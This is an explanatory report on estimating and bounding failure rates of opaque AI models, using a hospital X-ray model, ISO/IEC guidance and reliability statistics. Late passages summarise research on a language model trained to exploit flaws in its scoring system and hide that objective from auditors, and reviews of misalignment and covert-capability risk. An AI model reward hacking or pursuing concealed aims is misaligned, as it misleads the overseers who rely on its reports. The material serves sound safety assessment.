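The hospital could use labels from its radiologists to measure how often the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung, but not to learn why, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting the model's parameters. A risk form might account for this by adding points for any "complex or opaque model", much as the bank guidance lets complexity raise a model's inherent risk. Such a form treats two claims as one, that complex or opaque models fail more often and that their failure rate is harder to know.

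The assessor should raise the estimate if complex or opaque models fail more often, but if people only know less about them, the assessor should keep the estimate from the test results and widen the range around it. There is good evidence that opacity makes the failure rate harder to know. The evidence on whether complexity raises the rate is mixed, and much of the evidence on large modern models suggests that complexity lowers it.

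### Two models with the same clean test record

Suppose a hospital has two programs that decide which patients with chest pain need a doctor at once. One applies ten written rules, each based on a yes/no question. The other is a neural network that uses the same measurements. Each program has handled 300 cases, drawn at random from real use, without a failure. The tests therefore give both failure rates the same upper limit, about 1% (the next section explains the calculation).

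A nurse can learn more by reading the ten rules. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations, so the nurse could even list the program's decision for every one. Suppose the seventh rule asks whether the patient's temperature is above 38, and one ward records temperatures in Fahrenheit. The program will treat every patient from that ward as feverish. If the ward supplies 0.4% of patients, there is about a 30% chance that 300 random tests included none of them. The nurse can still find the fault by reading the rule, and can work out that it affects at most 0.4% of cases.

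The network might have the same fault. The nurse could not find out by reading its parameters, so the 300 tests are the only evidence. The network's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. It could also be lower than the ten rules' failure rate, because the network may have learned something about chest pain that the people who wrote the rules did not know.

Reading a model's rules isn't always enough to tell whether they're correct, since a rule can be clear and still medically wrong. The advantage of having readable rules also disappears as a model grows. ISO/IEC notes in its technical report on functional safety that even decision trees, which people have traditionally considered easy to inspect, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

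### Why nobody can test a repair on its own

Opacity also makes it harder to find out whether a repair worked. In ordinary safety software, engineers match each hazard with one or more measures against it, and usually design these measures not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. ISO/IEC explains that this doesn't work for black-box models. If a developer adds training data to deal with one hazard, the effect on the model is uncertain, and nobody can test it separately for each risk.

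Suppose the X-ray developer adds several hundred images from intensive care and retrains the model. The miss rate there falls from 20% to 15%. The hospital expects 300 collapsed lungs a year in intensive care, so the model would miss 15 fewer. But the model uses the same parameters for all patients, and retraining also raises the miss rate for adults on the fixed scanner from 2% to 3%. With 1,000 collapsed lungs a year in that group, the model would miss ten more. Across both groups it would miss only five fewer a year, but a developer who retested only the intensive care images would report 15 fewer.

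If one of the ten rules changed, the nurse could check just that rule and the few cases it affects. The developer of a network has to repeat the whole test after retraining, and the old results are then only weak evidence of how the network will perform. Even a full repeat would add little evidence about children, because the test set includes only five.

### What the technology classes permit

ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review using existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. Learned parameters can also qualify if engineers have analysed and verified them afterwards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no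 such methods are known.

Components of one product can fall into different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

The usage level describes what the technology does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but makes no automatic decisions (for example, it only runs diagnostics) |
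| B1 | Used only to develop the system; the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system; the resulting function cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Kept apart so that it cannot affect the safety function |

At levels A1 to C, engineers can use Class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional requirements suited to the level. For Class III, the report states that nobody knew of an adequate set of methods when it was published in 2024. At level D, the existing approach is enough for all three classes, because the separation protects the safety function whatever the AI does. The scheme also assumes that models at levels A1 to C have stopped learning before people use them, and only models at level D may keep learning.

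These levels are meant for electronic safety systems, such as one that stops a machine when a worker comes too close, so they apply to the X-ray tool only by analogy. The network would be Class II at best. If radiologists read every image within the hour anyway, the tool resembles level C. If the hospital cuts its night staff because it trusts the tool to pick out the urgent cases, the tool is closer to A1. The miss rate is the same either way, but the hospital needs far better evidence about it if it cuts staff.

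A new method for verifying neural networks could move a model from Class II to Class I without changing any of its outputs. The class is therefore a good guide to how wide the estimated range for the model's likelihood of failure should be, but not to the range's midpoint.

ISO/IEC is preparing TS 22440 to succeed the 2024 report. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. Committee voting on a draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The 2024 report remains current for now, and it contains no requirements that a developer could claim to meet.

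### Identical test scores, different behaviour

On the tissue slides described earlier, models with the same accuracy at familiar hospitals had very different accuracy at a new one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from familiar conditions. Similarly, someone who knows only that x + y = 10 can't tell whether x is 3 or 5.

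Training usually starts from random parameters, so a developer who runs the same process twice gets two different models. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting parameters. The resulting models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

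They found something similar in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies and tested them on images from four types of camera that were in the training data and one new type. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera. Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. The new camera had only 287 images, and small test sets produce some variation by chance, but a statistical check suggested that chance was not the whole explanation.

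The results for a skin-condition model were less clear. Accuracy on different skin types varied between copies of the model, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types analysed. The differences looked systematic only for type IV, on a standard six-step scale from light to dark, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

Language models can differ in the shortcuts they learn. In one study, researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). Yet when the sentences mentioned a profession, some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a version's ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

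#### Telling bad luck from bad data

Some hidden failures are the same in every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so using them would improve any copy's performance on that data. Training again with the same data won't help in such a case.

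A developer can use this difference to investigate a failure. If ten copies of the X-ray model all miss the same images, the cause probably lies in the training data or the images themselves. If only some copies miss them, the training data didn't determine how a model would classify those images, and the developer could choose a copy that does well on them and then confirm the choice on new images.

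The random start can't fully explain the spread in results on the tissue slides, because the spread remained in averages over ten training runs. Developers also make many other choices that hardly affect the ordinary test score, such as the design of the network or how fast it learns, and these can affect performance in new conditions as much as the random start does.

Underspecification is mainly a reason to widen the range. Some copies did better than average and others did worse, so a hospital might get one that does better than average on its scanner. Underspecification is also a reason to treat each retrained version as a new model. The hospital can't assume that version 2 will do as well as version 1 on portable images just because both miss 3.5% in the developer's test.

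### Whether bigger models fail more often

Older statistical theory gave a good reason to expect this. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. For example, a curve with ten parameters can pass exactly through ten measurements, including their errors, and swing wildly between them. Statisticians call this overfitting. Their guarantees about performance on new data therefore weakened as a model's capacity grew and strengthened as the number of examples grew.

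ISO/IEC follows this tradition when it suggests that developers try several model sizes and use smaller models as long as they meet the other objectives. It argues, without giving figures, that large models lead to "excess sensitivity", meaning that small changes in the input can change the result.

Neural networks do not fit the theory very well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave images random labels and found that standard networks could memorise all of them. The older theory gave no guarantee that networks with that much capacity would do well on new images, but they did when trained on the correct labels. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that errors on new data can rise as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit all the training examples, and fall again as it grows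 beyond that, so a medium-sized network can do worse than both a smaller and a larger one.

D'Amour and colleagues' own results include a comparison of two image classifiers. These are the average failure rates, with the image distortions at their strongest setting:

| Test images | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| Pixelated | 80.3% | 44.5% |
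| Altered contrast | 90.9% | 53.8% |
| Motion blur | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| Altered brightness | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 74.1% | 48.0% |

The larger model did better on every test. It had also learned from far more images, so the table doesn't show the effect of size alone. But an assessor who had added points for complexity would have wrongly rated the larger model as more likely to fail. The larger model was not always more predictable, however. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation between its copies was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller model, although on pixelated images the smaller model's copies varied more.

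#### The case of larger language models

The best-known evidence on the other side is Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They studied several families of language models, including early versions of GPT and LLaMA. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not create a range of easy questions on which they never failed. An assessor therefore could not assume a failure rate of zero for simple questions and concentrate on the hard ones.

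The smaller, older models also often avoided a question, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Whether this makes the newer models less reliable depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions correctly, declines 40% and gets 20% wrong, while its successor answers 65% correctly, declines 5% and gets 30% wrong. The failure rate falls from 60% to 35% if declined questions count as failures, but rises from 20% to 30% if only wrong answers do.

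The models in that study are now several generations old, so its figures are out of date. But its point about definitions still applies to any chatbot whose developer has trained it to refuse less often.

*Language in vivo vs. in silico* tested three chatbots of about the same age on whether sentences were grammatical. The largest, ChatGPT-4, clearly did best, but ChatGPT-3.5 did no better than Bard, which the researchers considered the smallest. The chatbots came from two companies and differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence for any general rule about how size affects performance.

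### Long tasks and repeated runs

For current systems, task length may predict failure better than model size. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and can't correct itself, it completes a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. At 0.1% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A difference in error rate that barely shows up in single-question tests can therefore determine whether a model is usable for long tasks.

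Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving language models the plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only to carry out many simple steps. Larger models completed far more steps correctly, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the tasks got longer, so the simple multiplication above would be too optimistic. One cause was that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone didn't fix this, but letting the models reason before answering reduced it.

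*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that a model repeats every time from errors that change from one attempt to the next. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of inconsistent errors. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings the larger models' errors were less consistent. Less consistent errors are not necessarily more frequent, but an investigator who runs the same task again may not see the failure a second time.

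Repeated runs matter even when a model seems excellent. *Beyond accuracy* reports on twelve language models used to automate medical assessment, each run three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so they could have ranked among the best if each model had been run only once. Three runs are still very few, since a model that fails on one run in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three.

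Checking a model's answers against a second model's catches fewer errors if the two tend to fail on the same questions. Two models that each fail on 5% of questions will both fail on only 0.25% if their failures are independent, but on the full 5% if their failures coincide completely, in which case the second model catches none of them. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Agreement between two opaque models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their failures were independent, and an assessor needs to measure how often they fail together.

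### Whether explanations lower the risk

An explanation can lower the risk if a developer uses it to repair the model, or if a doctor uses it to notice a wrong answer in time. It can't lower the failure rate by itself, because it doesn't change the model's outputs.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that important decisions should rest on models people can understand directly, rather than on opaque models with explanations added afterwards. In her view, an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones those are.

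Rudin also argued that people need not give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Her claim is strongest for tabular data like this, where each variable has a clear meaning. No such short list of rules exists for reading X-rays, although Rudin pointed to research on neural networks that explain a result by comparing parts of an image with known examples.

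The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they trusted it because it had been tested. In London's view, AI models should also earn trust through careful testing. This seems right for conditions that testers have covered. But D'Amour and colleagues' experiments show that a good result in familiar conditions guarantees little elsewhere, and a hospital can't test a model on every scanner it might buy.

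Understandable models don't always help users catch mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see exactly how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

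#### Explanations that miss the cause

Explanations for image models are often heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the result. ISO/IEC considers these techniques useful for understanding a decision, especially an unexpected one. It also cautions that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify calling its behaviour safe, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

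In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a problem that nobody already suspects. They trained models to rely on a misleading cue, such as a tag or a blurred background, and then applied three kinds of explanation: highlighting parts of the image, measuring the influence of concepts such as "stripes", and listing the training images that had mattered most. None worked reliably when the user didn't know what cue to look for, and blur was especially hard to detect. The highlighting methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model was not using.

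This makes a clean heat map weak evidence that a model is reliable. If the X-ray model relied on the blur typical of one scanner, the map might still highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. It would look reassuring, but the model would fail on images from a different scanner.

#### Access to the training data and the parameters

Deeper access to a model can help more than a finished explanation of how it works. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because documents in its training data described the scoring system as favoring this. Four teams who didn't know how the model had been trained then looked for anything worrying about it. The three teams with access to the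 model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how often an audit would succeed. The successful teams also had an advantage that real investigators may lack, because the training data included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. Still, the experiment suggests that a report from someone who could only question a model and found nothing wrong is a weak reason to narrow the range.

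### When the estimate depends on what a model cannot do

The same problem arises when developers assess whether their own models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, then considers their probable aims and the safeguards against them.

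METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and considered the Risk Report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

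The reasoning is easier to follow as a multiplication. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose nobody can tell what a model would attempt, so the first number could be anything up to 100%, but tests show that it would succeed at most 1% of the time. The result is then at most 1%, however opaque the model's aims are. If tests of the next model put its chance of success at 30%, the limit rises to 30%, although nobody has learned anything bad about its aims. (These figures are only for illustration.)

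An estimate of this kind holds only while the models' capabilities remain limited. Anthropic says that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the tests for this, and hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

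The review's limits also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the better access changed the result.

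### From an unexplained failure to a range

An assessor can summarize this in a short record for each known type of failure. In the X-ray example, the obvious failure to record is in intensive care, where the model missed nine of 45 collapsed lungs. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 10% to 35%, by the method in the next section.

1. **Record what access exists.** The hospital can see only the model's outputs, while the developer also has the parameters and the training images. The record should include anything withheld from the assessor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four leading developers, does this by stating whether redacted information was important to its conclusions.
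2. **Ask whether anyone has reproduced and explained the failures.** The developer runs the nine images again and the model misses them again. Seven show monitoring wires across the top of the lung, so the developer suspects the wires. But 20 of the 36 images that the model got right show them too. That makes seven misses in 27 images with wires and two in 18 without, which could easily be chance.
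3. **Test whether the explanation predicts new failures.** The hospital finds 80 more intensive care images with a collapsed lung, half of them with wires. The model misses 14 of the 40 with wires and four of the 40 without. The explanation has now predicted something.
4. **Check whether the repair held.** After retraining, the developer needs fresh images with wires, because the model may have learned the old ones by heart. It also has to repeat the tests for every other group of patients.

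The third step gives the hospital a better estimate. If half its intensive care cases have wires, the estimated miss rate on the new images is 22.5%, with a range of about 14% to 31%. The central estimate has risen slightly because the model failed more often in the new test, which is a legitimate reason to raise it. The range is narrower because there is more data. The hospital can also predict that the miss rate would be about 30% if the ward began to monitor more patients and 80% of cases had wires.

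Suppose instead that the model had missed nine of the 40 images in each group. The overall rate would again be 22.5%, and the range for the ward as it is today would be about the same. But the explanation would have failed, and the hospital would not know whether new equipment would make the model better or worse, so any forecast for a changed ward would need a wider range.

The statistical range is already valid for an opaque model under conditions that testers have sampled properly, so it needs widening only for conditions that nobody has tested. No study gives a standard multiplier for this, so the assessor has to use the best comparison available, such as the spread between retrained copies. For the fixed scanner, the hospital might keep the developer's 2% as its central estimate and use the tripling considered earlier to set an upper end of 6%. The studies of changed conditions could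 also justify raising the central estimate a little, but that would apply equally to a model whose workings anyone could read.

If someone raises the central estimate because a model is opaque and also widens the range for that reason, they count opacity twice. A cautious hospital doesn't need to do this. If it bases its decision on the upper end of the wider range, an opaque model already has to meet a stricter standard than one whose workings people have checked.

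Failure rates can't fall below zero, so a wide range usually stretches further up than down, which pulls the average above the most likely rate. If the hospital is 90% sure that a model fails 1% of the time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 20%, the average is 2.9%. The assessor should multiply severity by 2.9%, even though 1% remains the most likely rate. The assessor should also write down both possible rates and their probabilities, because a colleague who sees only "2.9%" might take it for a measured failure rate.

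## Calculating a failure probability from test results

The assessor calculates a range for the X-ray model's miss rate in intensive care, such as 10% to 35%, from the number of tests run and the number the model failed. The calculation is easiest to follow when a model has not failed any tests.

### No failures in n tests

A model that fails on a share p of demands passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of passing 300 tests in a row is 4.9%. An assessor who sees 300 clean tests can therefore reject failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Setting the probability to 5% gives the limit for any number of tests:

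(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. By this rule, a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean tests. The rule's limit is too high when there are very few tests. For ten clean tests, for example, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

The 95% means that assessors who used this method on many models would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular model fails less than 1% of the time may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

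Failures raise the limit, to about 4.7 / n after one and 6.3 / n after two. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 470 tests if the model fails one of them, and 630 if it fails two. The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. If the tester plans 300 tests but adds another 174 whenever the first 300 produce exactly one failure, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

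An assessor who also wants a lower limit splits the 5% between the two ends, which raises the upper limit slightly. The 10% to 35% range for intensive care is two-sided in this way.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule holds only if the tester samples tests from the same mix of demands that arises in real use, the outcomes are independent, the judge scores every outcome correctly, and the model stays the same. Zhao warns that running more tests reduces only the uncertainty from sampling. It does not correct for a biased judge or an unrepresentative mix of tests.

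A developer can easily end up with tests that aren't independent. If 300 X-rays came from 100 patients, with three nearly identical images of each, the model would probably pass or fail all three images of a given patient. The developer would then effectively have about 100 tests, and the limit would be 3%.

It can also be hard to know whether the model has stayed the same since it was tested. For a chatbot, Zhao counts the hidden instructions, document search, filters and routing between models as part of the tested system. The company that runs the service can change any of these without telling its customers, and the test results then apply to a version that is no longer in use.

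### Why testing cannot support very high reliability

Aviation regulators have traditionally wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For a system that runs continuously, the limit on the failure rate after T hours without a failure is 3 / T, so showing that it meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

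Two papers from 1993 set out the problem: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Butler and Finelli also rejected the obvious solution of having several teams write the same software and multiplying the failure rates of their versions. Multiplying the rates assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as confirming the original claim.

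Kalra and Paddock calculated the test mileage needed for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. The cars would also have to run the same software throughout, which few companies would accept.

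The invented hospital sees 300 collapsed lungs in about eight weeks, enough to check a claimed failure rate of 1%. Checking a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases, or 15 years, which is unrealistic. Claims of such low failure rates need another kind of evidence, such as a proof about the design or a separate safeguard, and nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network that reads X-rays.

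### The X-ray model at the hospital

To adapt the developer's miss rate of 3.5%, the hospital weights each stratum's miss rate by the share of its own cases that it expects to fall in that stratum.

| Stratum | Missed / tested | Miss rate | Two-sided 95% range | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed scanner | 16 / 800 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Adults, portable scanner on a ward | 9 / 150 | 6% | 2.8% to 11% | 30% | 1.8% |
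| Adults, portable scanner in intensive care | 9 / 45 | 20% | 10% to 35% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Children, any scanner | 1 / 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% | 5% | 1.0% |
| All | 35 / 1,000 | | | 100% | 6.8% |

The estimate rises from 3.5% to 6.8%, although the model has not changed. With 2,000 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital should expect the model to miss about 136, not 70.

After only five tests, the true miss rate for children could plausibly be as high as 72%. With children at 72% and the other three groups at their measured rates, the overall miss rate is about 9.4%. (The one-sided limit for children is 66%, which would give 9.1%.) The 9.4% figure shows the effect of a bad case in the group with the least data. It is not a 95% limit on the overall miss rate, because the other three measured rates could also be too high or too low. Setting all four groups to the top of their ranges gives 13.7%,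 but it is very unlikely that all four measured rates are that far too low at once.

For a rough overall range, the hospital can combine the sampling errors:

standard error = √ Σ (share² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / tests)

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a range of about 4% to 10%. The formula is unreliable for a group of five, but it helps with planning further tests. Intensive care and children each account for about 40% of the sum under the square root, and adults on the fixed scanner for only 3%. If the miss rates stayed the same, testing another 100 children would cut the standard error to 1.1 points, while testing another 100 adults on the fixed scanner would barely change it.

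All these figures assume that the miss rate within each stratum is the same at the hospital as in the developer's test. If the miss rate on the hospital's fixed scanner were three times the rate in that test, as in the earlier example, the total would be 8.8% even without the stress test.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The 3 / n rule uses only the test results. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which is what they believed about the failure rate before testing, and then gives more weight to the failure rates that best predict the results.

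The hospital in the earlier example was 90% sure that a model fails 1% of the time, but saw a 10% chance that the true rate was 20%. It runs ten tests, and the model passes them all. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all ten with a probability of 90.4%, and one that fails 20% of the time with a probability of 10.7%. The hospital multiplies each figure by its prior probability, which gives 0.9 × 0.904 = 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.107 = 0.011. The probability that the true rate is 20% is now 0.011 / (0.814 + 0.011), or 1.3%, and the average failure rate falls from 2.9% to about 1.2%.

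Ten clean tests alone would have ruled out only failure rates above 26%, so most of the reassurance came from the prior. The 1.2% is justified only if the hospital had a good reason for its 90%.

An assessor could try to avoid this by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the upper limit is almost the same as under the 3 / n rule. But the chance that the next n tests will also be clean is only about 50%, much as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out for hours of operation. After 300 clean cases, the chance of no misses in the hospital's next 2,000 would be about 13%.

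### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use the beliefs they can defend without specifying a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example "I am 90% confident that this model fails at most 0.5% of the time". The calculation then uses whichever prior fits this statement but gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

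Let a be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most g, and let b be the limit that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean tests, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is:

a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all the confidence in a good model at exactly g, the failure probability at which a good model is least likely to pass every test. It puts all the doubt just above b, where a model that doesn't meet the claim is most likely to pass them all.

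Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.5% needs about 150 tests without a failure, half as many as under the 3 / n rule. One who starts out only 50% confident of that bound needs about 585, almost twice as many as under the rule. An assessor who is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1%, but can't justify a stricter bound, will never get beyond 90% confidence through testing. Under the worst prior consistent with that belief, a model that meets the claim and one that doesn't fail at practically the same rate, so the assessor can't use tests to distinguish them.

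#### Logs that leave out the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies this method to a monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. The paper considers what happens if the log records a failure but not which kind it was.

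Whether the log gives the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it matters a great deal after one. In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and the monitor then makes roughly 900 billion decisions before its first failure. To get back to 95% confidence, the assessor needs about ten billion more decisions without a failure if the log doesn't give the type of failure, and about ten trillion if it does.

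Better information makes the assessor's job harder here because it changes which priors are possible, including the worst one. When the log records only "failure", even a good monitor must occasionally produce one. When it records "missed danger", the worst prior can be one under which a good monitor practically never misses a danger and nearly all its rare failures are needless interventions. A single miss is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The figure of ten trillion also depends on the assessor ruling out rates below one in a quadrillion for either type of failure. Without that limit, no number of clean decisions would restore the lost confidence.

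Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative, and few engineers would hold such an extreme prior. But the practical advice takes little effort to follow. A hospital should log missed cases and false alarms separately. If it has only a total, it can repeat the calculation for every possible split and use the lowest result.

The assessor can also allow for doubt that the test outcomes are independent. With any such doubt, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures might only mean that conditions stayed easy.

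### Language models and uncertain use

HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built for language models, also uses a range of priors, but it groups the tasks and accounts for the user's mix of them. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides these into smaller groups. Each group's estimate draws on results from the other groups in its domain, which helps when a group has few results of its own. For the prior, an assessor might state that reliability is probably between 80% and 90%, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would justify. The software repeats the calculation across the range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results.

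The shares of use can be uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to express each share as a range. If m of M logged demands belong to a group, its share lies between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight given to prior belief. With s set to 2, a log with 5 children among 100 patients gives a share of 4.9% to 6.9%. With 100 children among 2,000 patients, the range narrows to 5.0% to 5.1%.

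HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of getting several tasks right in a row. On a mix of 85% reading questions and 15% coding, the four models tested had roughly an 80% to 87% chance of getting the next task right. That implies about an 11% to 25% chance of getting ten in a row right. This mix came from the sizes of the test sets, not from real users.

It is less clear that HIP-LLM makes the estimates more accurate. In a simulation with 1,900 test results, a known reliability of 58.6% and the correct mix, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. A simple calculation without borrowing gave 57.8%. A larger simulation doesn't settle this, because for two of its three mixes the published central estimates lie outside their 90% ranges, which is impossible. The stronger argument for the method is that it shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

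Borrowing can also mislead when the groups are less alike than the assessor thinks. If the hospital pooled children with adults, the estimate for children would move towards the adult rates, whether or not the model reads both groups' X-rays equally well.

### Mistaken judges and repeated runs

HIP-LLM treats every verdict on an answer as correct. In practice, companies often have another language model judge the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers from the same model. If c is the share of real failures that the judge catches and w is the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the true failure rate is:

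p = (measured rate − w) / (c − w)

Suppose the judge marks 5% of a chatbot's answers as failures, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 2% of good answers. The true failure rate is then about 3.8%. If the judge instead wrongly fails 4% of good answers, the true rate is about 1.3%, and if it wrongly fails 1%, the true rate is about 5.1%. For a fairly reliable chatbot, the estimate can depend more on the judge's false alarm rate than on the number of tests. Experts have to measure that rate by checking a sample of verdicts, because a second judge may agree with the first only because they share a bias.

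In Zhao's example of a claim that addresses these details, a customer-service chatbot is acceptable only if the 95% upper limit on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per billing conversation. Meeting this limit would take 119 conversations with no serious failures detected if the judge is perfect, or about 150 if the judge misses a fifth of the failures.

Repeating a test does not replace running a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks at the first attempt, and 49.4% when Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 85%. The model mostly failed on the same tasks every time, so a tester would learn much more about the overall failure rate from 771 different tasks than from three attempts at each of 257.

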